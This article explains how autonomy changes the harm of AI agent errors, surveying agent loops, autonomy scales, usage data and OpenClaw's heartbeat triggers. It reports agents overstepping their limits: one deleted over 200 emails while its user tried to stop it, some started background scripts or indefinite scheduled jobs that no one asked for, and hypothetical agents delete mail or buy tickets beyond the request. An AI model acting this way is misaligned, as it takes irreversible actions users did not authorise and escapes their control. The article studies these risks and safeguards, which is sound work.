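# Autonomy risk in AI agents: how acting without approval changes the cost of an error

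## How an agent differs from a chatbot

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out one after another, through other software, to complete a task someone has set. A chatbot answers a person's message and leaves any action to that person. Both usually run on a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, and they can use the same model. The software around the model shows its output to a person in a chatbot and turns some of that output into commands in an agent.

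The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that computer scientists have used it in conflicting ways since the 1970s, and the big AI companies still emphasize different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". In Anthropic's definition, the model directs its own steps and use of tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, apply a stricter test, which requires a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing. This definition is the most useful of the three for thinking about errors, because it identifies the process by which a wrong output leads to a change in the world.

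### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to look through an inbox and suggest which emails to archive or delete. The request goes first to the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop. The harness assembles the prompt, the full text the model will receive, from standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to search a mailbox, open a message or delete it.

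*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which generates either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user. In the inbox example, the model might first request a search for unread mail more than a month old. The harness runs the search and appends the list, the model requests the text of the first message, and so on until there are suggestions to show. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls this way before the user gets a reply.

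*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In its example, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The user does not specify which files to open and, because each step depends on the result of the one before, cannot know the trajectory (the full sequence of steps in a run) in advance.

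According to the same documentation, a model without tools can only respond with text. Bolin points out that with tools, the closing message is no longer the whole output, and a coding agent's main product is often the files it has written or changed. The closing message then reports on that work, but it is also generated text, so a user who reads only that message is relying on it to be accurate.

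The model can act on the mailbox only through requests to the harness, which applies fixed rules to determine whether and how to execute them. The harness is therefore the natural place for a safeguard, and Reid and colleagues put approval checkpoints there, where the software holds an action until a person allows it. They also caution that saying an agent "plans" describes a pattern in its output and does not imply anything like human understanding.

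The harness also handles most of the agent's memory. With every query, Codex sends the model the accumulated record of the conversation, including tool results, and that record connects one step to the next. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one query, so the record cannot grow forever. When it nears the limit, the harness compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost at this point, and advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session. Claude Code also loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of any notes the agent saved earlier, but otherwise a new session begins with a fresh context window. So if the inbox user types "leave anything from my accountant alone" at the start of a long session, that instruction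 may be lost in compaction while the agent still has the deletion tool.

### One error, two paths

Suppose a landlord's email contains the only copy of a signed lease, but it looks like an automated notice, and the model wrongly labels it safe to delete.

With a chatbot, the user pastes the email into a chat window, and the reply wrongly advises deleting it. The user may then delete the email, remember the lease and keep it, or do nothing. Until the user acts, the mailbox is unchanged, and the error has produced only a misleading sentence.

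If an agent has a deletion tool and no approval gate (a point at which it must wait for a person's permission), the same misclassification produces a tool call containing that email's identifier. The harness executes the call, and the mail server removes the message and returns a confirmation. The harness then adds the confirmation to the prompt, and the run continues with the next email. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a hallucination (a confident fabrication) gives incorrect text in a plain language model but can drive incorrect actions in an agent. The agent may fill in a tool call with invented details or act on a situation that does not exist.

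With an agent, nobody sees the misclassification before the agent acts on it, and there is no pause in which the user might remember the lease. Nobody else decides what to do with the email, because the agent misclassifies it and disposes of it in the same output. The missing decision is probably the most serious loss. The user knows things about their own affairs that aren't in the message, and a delay would do little good if nobody with that knowledge used it.

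In this example the user asked only for suggestions, so deleting anything also oversteps the request, which is a separate fault. Even if the user had told the agent to delete whatever looked worthless, the agent would have deleted the lease with no one there to object.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents from two public repositories and sorts them by the role people had when the system failed. In the 453 low-autonomy cases, the user took part in each contribution the system made. In the 242 high-autonomy cases, the system took the lead, and the user had delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. The paper identifies 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred in both groups but took different forms. One kind is an error that nobody notices in time. The low-autonomy example is a report by the consultancy Deloitte for an Australian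 government department, which contained fabricated references that were discovered only when an outside academic read it. The high-autonomy example is a coding agent from the company Lovable that wrote an access check backwards, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

These counts cannot show whether agents fail more or less often than chatbots. They reflect what the press reported, and Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from their relative size. The "low autonomy" group also includes systems other than chatbots, such as an Amazon Alexa speaker that recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The study is persuasive on how failures differ in kind. At high autonomy, the system has already changed files, another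 system or someone else's affairs before a user can dispute the error.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, also distinguishes agents from systems that produce text or images for people to review. Because agents act directly, their failures could cause harm with no opportunity for anyone to intervene.

### How chatbots do harm

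Chatbots can still be dangerous, and some of the gravest cases that Wang and colleagues collected involve only conversation. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide in February 2024, after ten months in which he became intensely attached to a companion chatbot on Character.AI. A lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had fueled the attachment. A 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died while trying to travel to an address that a chatbot had given him after claiming to be real.

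More such claims are reaching the courts. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which brings such cases, announced three more suits against OpenAI, alleging that negligence caused a 15-year-old's death and mental health harms. These are plaintiffs' allegations, not findings.

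Many other errors have caused more ordinary damage. Bengio and colleagues cite legal briefs that relied on nonexistent precedents, a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that a chatbot made up, and a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

In each of these cases, the output changed what a person believed or felt, and the harm came through what that person then did. A reader can catch an error but may not. Deloitte's report cost A$440,000 and was still published with an invented quotation from a court judgment. The protection is weaker in the companion chatbot cases, because the only person in a position to question the output is the one whose judgment the conversation is wearing down. An agent's error, meanwhile, may be as minor as a newsletter moved to the wrong folder. Whether a person stands between the output and the act is therefore a poor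 guide, on its own, to how bad an error will be, though it does determine who could have stopped the error and when.

### Autonomy, agency and capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from agency and capability. Autonomy is the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" means only some impetus for action. In practice, an agent's tools limit what it can carry out. Capability is how well the agent performs, for instance on benchmark tasks. People often call an agent "more autonomous" when they mean that it can do more things, which is agency, or that it does them better, which is capability.

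Feng and colleagues contrast two agents to separate agency from autonomy. One has only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of calculations unsupervised, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The other has more agency because it has many tools, but less autonomy because it keeps asking its user for feedback before continuing. Capability can vary independently of both. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer requires it to consult the user before each action, and a fairly weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. Autonomy in this sense is a design decision, which they grade in five levels according to the role left to the user.

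The inbox agent shows why it is useful to separate agency, autonomy and capability. Giving it a deletion tool raises its agency. Removing the requirement to ask before each deletion raises its autonomy. Using a better model raises its capability and presumably means fewer leases get mistaken for automated notices, but any remaining mistakes still reach the mail server without review. A developer who wants to prevent the loss of a lease could change any of the three, and the cheapest change may not involve the model.

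Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration and not on its tools. A voice assistant such as Siri asks for the user's input at most steps, whereas developers can configure a coding agent to complete many steps from one prompt. Stein sorts tools into those that read data, those that analyze it and those that modify something outside the agent. A tool of the third kind lets an agent send an email as well as draft it. Among tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard for connecting agents to other software, these action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Some downloaded tools may go unused, but a shift of that size is still good evidence that agents' capacity to act is growing. The download figures don't show how many of those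 agents need approval before they act.

Lassiter and Bent use "autonomy" differently, to mean a system's capacity to operate without external guidance, which they count as one of five traits that make a system more or less agent-like. By that definition, a more capable model can be more autonomous even if its developer makes it ask permission at every step. Feng and colleagues' definition is more useful for questions of risk because it describes something a developer can change without retraining the model. They acknowledge that capability can still influence autonomy. An agent that gets stuck every few steps will in practice need a person nearby, whatever its settings.

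### Four dimensions of the inbox task

"Without user involvement" can mean several things. Sorting an inbox is mundane, but Wang and colleagues recount a similar task that went wrong in February 2026, when an agent deleted more than 200 emails while its user tried to stop it. Four features of such a task affect how much harm an error does.

The trigger is whatever starts a run. Here it is the user's own message, an arrangement that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* calls a turn-based loop. It could also be a schedule, an incoming email or a heartbeat, which is a periodic wake-up that makes the agent check for work. Multi-step execution is the chain of tool calls the agent makes before anyone checks them, which might be a single search or a pass through ten years of mail. Impact scope is the set of things those calls can change and how much each change matters. An agent that can only apply labels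 has a much smaller impact scope than one that can empty the trash. Interruptibility is whether the user can halt the run in time after seeing the lease disappear, and leave the mailbox in a safe state.

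## Scales for measuring autonomy

Most published scales grade autonomy as a single level, even though what triggers an agent, how many steps it carries out, how much it can affect and how easily it can be interrupted can vary separately. This approach dates back to at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person does everything, and at the highest, the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. At one level near the middle, the computer acts only if the person approves, and at the next level up, it acts unless the person stops it in time.

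Regulators of self-driving cars use a similar scale, SAE J3016, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts for AI agents. It runs from level 0, where the driver does all the driving, to level 5, where the car needs no driver under any conditions. At level 2, the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over.

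Rating autonomy on a single axis works tolerably well for cars, since every vehicle on the scale does much the same job. Agents can do a much wider range of tasks, so Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that one axis is not enough for them.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels with a single agent, keeping the model, the tools and the user's request the same and changing only how the agent involves the user. The inbox agent from the previous section can be described at each level in the same way.

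At level 1 the user is an operator who works through the mailbox, decides what to do next, and calls on the agent for single tasks such as summarizing a long thread. The agent might suggest deleting the landlord's email, but it deletes nothing until the user tells it to. Microsoft Copilot is one example at this level.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, perhaps keeping all mail from the landlord and the accountant and leaving the newsletters to the agent. The two then work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. The lease is safe if the user remembers, when dividing the work, that the landlord's mail needs care.

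A level 3 agent treats the user as a consultant. It plans and does most of the work, and it asks for preferences and knowledge that only the user has, such as whether any senders need special treatment. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take control directly. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the agent asks the right question at the right time.

At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can set the conditions beforehand, such as approval for every permanent deletion. Without such a rule, the agent has to work out which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues admit may be hard. In the lease example, an agent that has mistaken the email for an automated notice will probably also rate its deletion as trivial, so the same mistake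 that leads it to delete the email also keeps it from asking for approval.

At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. The examples are research systems, including Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make an exception for closed environments, and for tasks so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

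To place an agent on this scale, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks with a person on standby. In the first round the person does nothing, and an agent that reaches a chosen success threshold counts as level 5. If the agent falls short, the person gives approvals and rejections in the next round, then preferences and advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The agent's level corresponds to the least involvement it needed to reach the threshold.

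This procedure fits poorly with their view of autonomy as a design decision. Suppose a careless inbox agent runs every night with nobody watching. It would fail the first round, pass only with help, and be rated level 3 or 4, although in daily use its owner is at best an observer. The test would understate the autonomy of unreliable, unsupervised agents, whose errors are the most likely to go uncaught. Ordinary benchmarks don't solve this problem either. Lassiter and Bent note that even the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which standardizes evaluation across nine benchmarks, measures only specific capabilities, such as solving competitive programming problems.

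### Scores with several parts

OpenAI published a broader account in 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, use the word "agenticness" for how far a system can pursue complex goals in complex settings, adapting as it goes and with little direct supervision. They break it into four components:

- goal complexity, meaning how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve
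- environmental complexity, which grows with the number of domains, parties and tools involved and with the length of the task
- adaptability to unexpected circumstances
- independent execution, or how reliably the system achieves its goals with limited human intervention.

Independent execution is the only component that concerns supervision, and it also depends on reliability. If two agents both run unattended, the one that makes more mistakes would score lower. The other components mostly describe what an agent can do, regardless of what its developer or user allows.

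In an example from the same paper, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The size of the loss depends on how much the agent can spend and how long the airline gives customers to cancel, neither of which is a component of agenticness. Shavit and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's actions, requiring approval and keeping the agent interruptible, but they treat these as safety practices, so adding an off switch would not change an agent's agenticness.

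Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the parts separate. They give each system four grades from 0 to 5 and call the set an "agentic profile". Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the power to perceive and change the environment. Goal complexity rises from a single aim that the agent pursues directly to many subgoals that it must balance and put in order. Generality runs from one task, such as a single game, to everything that human minds can do. They apply the grades to four systems:

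| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo, a self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, but the worst AlphaGo can do is lose a game, while Claude with tools can control a web browser and send commands to other software. The autonomy grade alone doesn't show this difference, so the profile, which also grades other properties, is clearly better than a single scale.

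The efficacy grade also has a gap, because it has no obvious place for agents that act directly through software. A grid sets the grade by combining how much the agent can change with the kind of environment it acts in, which is simulated, mediated (the agent affects the real world only through people) or physical. A small impact in a physical environment earns a 3, the same as an intermediate impact in a mediated one. The inbox agent doesn't clearly fit any of these environments, since a mail server is not a simulation, no person stands between the agent and the deletion, and the agent handles no physical objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets its 3 as a mainly mediated system with some capacity to act directly through software. But agents normally act directly through software, so this kind of action probably deserves its own column.

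An agent that can only observe also scores 0 on the grid, however sensitive the data it reads. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as a rough guide and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also applies the levels to products on the market. It covers 30 widely used or commercially significant agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information such as documentation, websites and demos, and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

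Autonomy levels differ by type of product. Chat assistants such as Claude and Gemini are at levels 1 to 3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, are at levels 4 to 5. Two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, give the user little opportunity to steer once the task has begun. Enterprise platforms, which companies use to build agents for their own workflows, are at levels 1 to 2 during design and often at levels 3 to 5 once the agent is running.

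The project's website, the AI Agent Index, lists 13 of the 30 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, beyond tests of the underlying model, for only four of those 13: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The other developers may have run tests and kept the results private, but prospective buyers still have no published evidence of how those agents behave when acting with little supervision.

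The levels should be read with some caution because they rest on what companies wrote about their products. For platforms that let customers build agents, Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable version a customer could readily configure, so the results lean toward the upper end of what is possible and may not reflect typical use. Products also change quickly, and the snapshot is almost a year old.

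Each scale numbers its levels differently, so a level given without its scale can mislead even when the grading is sound. To qualify for the index, an agent needed at least "intermediate autonomy", which is level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Staufer and colleagues treat that as equivalent to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

### Autonomy in actual use

An autonomy level describes what a developer or user has set an agent up to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers what happened when people used agents. It draws on interactive use of Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions, and on a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Anthropic could not link the API calls into sessions, so it had a model rate each call separately for risk and autonomy.

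The main measure for Claude Code was turn length, the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops because it has finished, asked a question or been interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and over several months the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

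Anthropic observed that the rise was smooth even as new models came out. If better models were the only cause, the figure should have jumped at each release. Users probably also came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks while the product around the model improved. This reading is reasonable, but the figure fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic's possible explanations include a user base that doubled by mid-February and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. If a change in who uses the product, or what they use it for, can move the figure, a rise need not mean that any particular user is giving the agent more freedom.

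Turn length is also a rough proxy because several other factors affect it. A faster model finishes the same work in less time, and Anthropic had just released a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. Subagents, additional agents that work in parallel on parts of a task, also shorten turns, while harder tasks lengthen them.

More importantly for the harm an error can do, a turn's length does not show what the agent did. One inbox agent could permanently delete 200 emails in 40 seconds, while another might take half an hour to read and label the same emails. Measured by turn length, the agent that only labels looks far more autonomous.

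Anthropic warns that turn length is not directly comparable with the task estimates from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The agent's own running time on those tasks could be much shorter. METR also tests models without human interaction or real-world consequences. Anthropic still suggests that models could handle more latitude than people give them.

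*SWE-chat* (April 2026), a later study of coding agents in real use, found that the median Claude Code turn took about 20 seconds, 90 percent took less than a minute and a half, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The typical turn was shorter than in Anthropic's figures, and the extreme turn was longer. The two studies drew on different groups of users, so these differences are not evidence of a trend. Both found many brief turns and a few very long ones, so an average would not describe either kind.

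Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measures autonomy without relying on time, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A classifier attributed the decisions in each session to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took about 16 actions per prompt where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

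These measures are better than turn length for judging how much work an agent does between instructions, because a faster model doesn't change them. However, they count reading a file and deleting one as one action each. The division of decisions helps show whose decision led to an error. In the inbox case, the user would decide to clear out old mail, and the agent would decide which messages qualified. That is about the usual split in the figures for coding, and the mistake over the lease would be part of the agent's decisions.

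The turn-length and actions-per-prompt figures come from interactive sessions, in which a person is present at least at the start. The Anthropic report from June excludes non-interactive use, which it describes as "a substantial share of activity". Actions per prompt also makes little sense for an agent that starts on a timer, without a user's prompt. The best available data on autonomy in use are therefore least informative about agents that run unattended.

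### Where a single level fails

A scale of autonomy levels works best when each product has one level, but many don't. Staufer and colleagues point out that a single chat interface can range from answering questions at level 1 to acting on websites at level 4, and users may not realize that a request has crossed from one to the other. HubSpot's Breeze, an enterprise platform, lets customers decide for each action whether the agent needs approval. Approval is the default, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes can run in the background without it.

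The level of autonomy also depends on the user. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that the autonomy they reported giving coding agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of task. Many also wanted the level to change partway through a job. About 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

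One remedy is to measure human involvement more finely. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with agents for molecular research, suggests reporting an intervention rate alongside the level:

R = N_gate / N_decision

The rate of required stops is N_gate / N_decision, where N_gate is the number of points where the agent must wait for a person and N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. An inbox agent that makes 200 such decisions and must stop for 10 of them has a rate of 0.05. The rate distinguishes agents that have the same autonomy level but depend on people to very different degrees. It doesn't show whether the 10 stops are for permanent deletions or for decisions about which folder to use.

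An agent's settings can't show whether the person approving its actions pays attention. Hsu and colleagues would therefore assign a bank's agent to one of their tiers based partly on its approval logs. If the settings require a person to approve every material action but the logs show reflexive acceptance, they count the agent as one tier more autonomous than its settings imply. This seems right, since approval without thought adds little supervision. It also means that an agent's tier can rise without any change to the software.

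Another remedy is to define each level by several properties. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out five levels of "allowed autonomy". At level 3, the agent acts under supervision and remains interruptible and reversible. Higher levels drop both step-by-step supervision and routine reversibility. But supervision and reversibility do not have to change together. A user can carefully approve an irreversible deletion, and an unattended agent may only be able to add labels. The paper acknowledges that reversibility depends heavily on the application.

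*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) avoids this by using two scales. It adopts the five levels of autonomy and adds five levels of agency, which rise from working only with supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to making changes that are hard to undo. Safin and Balta treat who must approve an action as a matter of autonomy, and whether anyone can undo it as a property of the action itself. A tool that scans new legislation and posts briefings therefore scores high on autonomy and low on agency, as does the calculator agent described earlier.

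Two scales are a large improvement on one, but they still omit what starts the agent and how quickly someone can stop it. Consider two inbox agents, both at level 5 because the user only observes:

| Dimension | Labeling agent | Cleanup agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user's request | A heartbeat every 30 minutes |
| Multi-step execution | One pass through this week's mail | No fixed limit |
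| Impact scope | Can add and remove labels | Can delete mail permanently and send replies |
| Interruptibility | An off switch in the mail app | An off switch on a computer in another building |

Two agents can be accurately rated at the same level of autonomy even though the same mistake does more harm with one than the other, so the level alone would not help anyone choose between them. For example, an agent that labels files might misread a landlord's email and put the wrong label on a lease while the user is still at the keyboard. A cleanup agent that makes the same mistake at 3 a.m. would delete the lease, and it may keep deleting files until someone wakes up and reaches the computer it runs on.

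A higher autonomy level does not always mean a more dangerous agent. Hsu and colleagues observe that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, though access to sensitive data can change the comparison. Feng and colleagues note that if a level 4 agent can earn money after one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent that earns money on its own.

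Hsu and colleagues' scheme comes closest to a full profile of an agent. It records the agent's autonomy tier, the setting it may work in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it, including any means of interrupting it. It sorts the actions into 12 classes, graded mainly by reversibility. It has no separate axis for what starts a run, although that affects whether anyone is around to use the controls. The scheme is still a working draft aimed at financial firms.

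A drawback of profiles is that they do not rank agents. A regulator who wants to require audits above some threshold, or a company that wants a simple rule for its staff, needs a cutoff, and four separate descriptions do not supply one. Feng and colleagues have such a use in mind when they propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate and would need renewal whenever its tools or environment change. Certifying a level makes sense if the question is how much a user must take part. Judging how much harm an error could do takes more information, which developers do not always publish. Staufer and colleagues found four products that run autonomously and have no documented way to stop them.

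## What starts an agent when nobody has asked

Autonomy scales rarely cover what starts a run, although the trigger largely determines whether anyone is around when the agent makes a mistake. A run can start from a user's message, a schedule, an outside event or a heartbeat, which is a periodic check for work. Outside events include incoming emails and failed software tests. In Claude Code, an automated test can send a failure directly into the agent's session, according to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*.

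Scheduled jobs and heartbeats both run on a timer. A person chooses a scheduled job's task in advance, whereas a heartbeat has the agent go through a general checklist, and the model decides each time whether anything on it calls for action.

People may still start most of what agents do. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran a group of agents for two weeks in February 2026 on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps, files and other tools. People initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to make progress on their own, and they kept asking for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act autonomously.

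But a message can also create a trigger that outlasts it. In two of the tests, a researcher made requests to agents that the researcher did not own. In one, the researcher asked an agent named Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then watch the file for changes. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In the other, the researcher asked two agents to respond to each other's messages. They kept going for about an hour, and one of them set up a scheduled job to look for new messages indefinitely.

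### One heartbeat in OpenClaw

Suppose the inbox user runs OpenClaw and has written a two-line checklist: look for anything urgent, and delete automated notices more than a month old. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation, as of October 2026, describes what happens next.

By default, OpenClaw's heartbeat timer goes off every 30 minutes. OpenClaw skips the run if the agent is busy, the time is outside the hours the user has set, or the checklist exists but is empty. If there is no checklist, the run goes ahead and the model determines what to do. In early 2026 the checklist was a text file called HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw now keeps it in a database, attached to the heartbeat job.

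OpenClaw then sends the model a standard prompt with the checklist appended. The model receives this as a user message at the end of the user's existing conversation with the agent. The prompt contains instructions to follow the checklist, leave tasks from earlier chats alone, and reply with a set code word if nothing needs attention.

From here the run is an ordinary agent loop, which can last up to ten minutes unless the user sets another limit. The agent can also replace its own checklist during the run, so at the next heartbeat it may follow instructions that no person wrote.

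If the model produces an alert, OpenClaw sends it to the owner as a direct message. As recently as July 2026, OpenClaw delivered heartbeat messages to nobody unless the user chose a destination. If the model returns the code word, OpenClaw drops the reply and hides the prompt from the chat history. Some users have custom prompts with an older code word, which OpenClaw still accepts at the start or end of a reply, discarding up to 300 characters of accompanying text. The user would never see a reply such as "Removed one old notice from your landlord" followed by the older code word.

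An empty chat may therefore mean that nothing needed attention. But the agent may also have deleted the lease as an automated notice, and the model may not have rated the deletion worth reporting. Or the heartbeat may never have run. Shapira and colleagues found that scheduled jobs often failed to start until an OpenClaw upgrade on February 10, and OpenClaw currently skips a heartbeat if it cannot identify an owner to send alerts to.

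*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenClaw with two similar programs, Hermes and NanoClaw. All three can finish a background run without showing the user a message. Hermes, like OpenClaw, has a code word that stops delivery, but it saves the output of every scheduled run so a user can look it up later. NanoClaw has no such code word and delivers whatever final text the agent addresses to the user, so the user sees nothing only if the agent produces no such text.

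### What each trigger removes

A typed request reflects what the user wants at that moment. The user is there to see at least the start of the work, and the chat keeps a record of both the request and the reply. Some or all of this is missing with the other triggers.

| Trigger | Where the instructions come from | Who is likely to be there | What the chat shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | A request written for the occasion | The user, at least at the start | The request and the reply |
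| Schedule | A task the user set up earlier | Possibly nobody | Usually the result |
| Outside event | Earlier instructions, plus text from the event | Possibly nobody | Depends on the delivery settings |
| Heartbeat | A general checklist | Possibly nobody | Only what the model flags |

An agent has fewer options for handling unclear instructions when it runs unattended. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes an "unattended run contract" for event-driven runs and for scheduled jobs that have their own session. Under this contract, the model receives instructions that no one is present to clarify or approve, and that its final reply must be finished work, not a plan or a question. This makes sense for a report due at 7 a.m., but it stops an inbox agent that cannot classify the landlord's email from using the simplest safeguard, asking a person. The agent can still report that it failed,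 but only if the model treats the uncertainty as a failure.

When an outside event starts an agent, someone other than the user may control when it runs and part of what it reads. If an agent runs on incoming mail, anyone who knows the email address can start it and give it text to read. OpenClaw's *Automations* recommends a restricted reader for agents triggered by Gmail messages, which seems a sensible minimum.

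The missing record matters mostly after the agent has acted. A user who sees "I deleted 14 notices" in the chat can object within minutes. Without that message, the user may not learn of the deletion until they need the lease, and the delay can make the same error much more harmful.

### Old instructions in new situations

An agent that starts without a request often acts on old instructions. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* recommends writing these into a file that the agent loads in every session, and describes the result as "permanent operating authority". Each order should state what the agent may do, what triggers it, which actions need approval, and when to stop and ask for help.

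Suppose the user writes the rule about automated notices in March, when every such message is a delivery update or a password reminder. In September the landlord switches to an electronic signing service, which sends the signed lease from a no-reply address. Once the email is more than a month old, the agent deletes it. This time the model has classified the email correctly and the agent has followed the rule exactly, but the user wrote the rule before ever seeing an automated notice worth keeping. A more capable model might notice the attachment and hold off on deleting the email, but it would be departing from a clear instruction, possibly with nobody there to consult.

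Shapira and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they told an agent to "check your email and respond when appropriate" and it kept replying to emails it had already answered. Someone giving that instruction in person would assume one reply per email is enough. The researchers first had the agent devise its own way to keep track of replies, and eventually limited it to unread mail. They needed several days of revisions to make the instruction work unattended.

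Approvals can become outdated too. In one of OpenClaw's sample orders, the owner reviews every social media post for 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. The owner would have seen a month of ordinary posts. If the company then recalls a product, the agent may still publish an advertisement for it that day. Similarly, when a scheduled job needs permission to run a command, the user can choose "Always allow", and later runs of that job can use the command without new approval.

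OpenClaw advises starting with narrow authority, listing forbidden actions, writing rules for when the agent should stop, and reviewing the logs every week. The stopping rules help with problems their author can imagine, such as a missing data source or a figure far outside its normal range. They would not catch the lease, because it looks like any other notice.

There are also checks when a user first sets up a job. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the agent may offer to schedule a task after the user has requested it several times. It restates the task and schedule in plain words, waits for the user to confirm, and then runs the job once so the user can see the output. This test is a good way to expose a badly worded instruction, but it only covers the mail in the inbox that day. A job can also keep running long after its purpose has gone, even if the user deletes the conversation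 that created it. An expiry date would address this more directly than a test, because the user would have to reread the instruction to renew the job.

In version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw removed an experimental feature that extracted follow-up tasks from conversations and raised them during heartbeats. The feature had been one source of instructions that users never gave. Users who want a reminder now have to create one explicitly.

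### The heartbeat memory study

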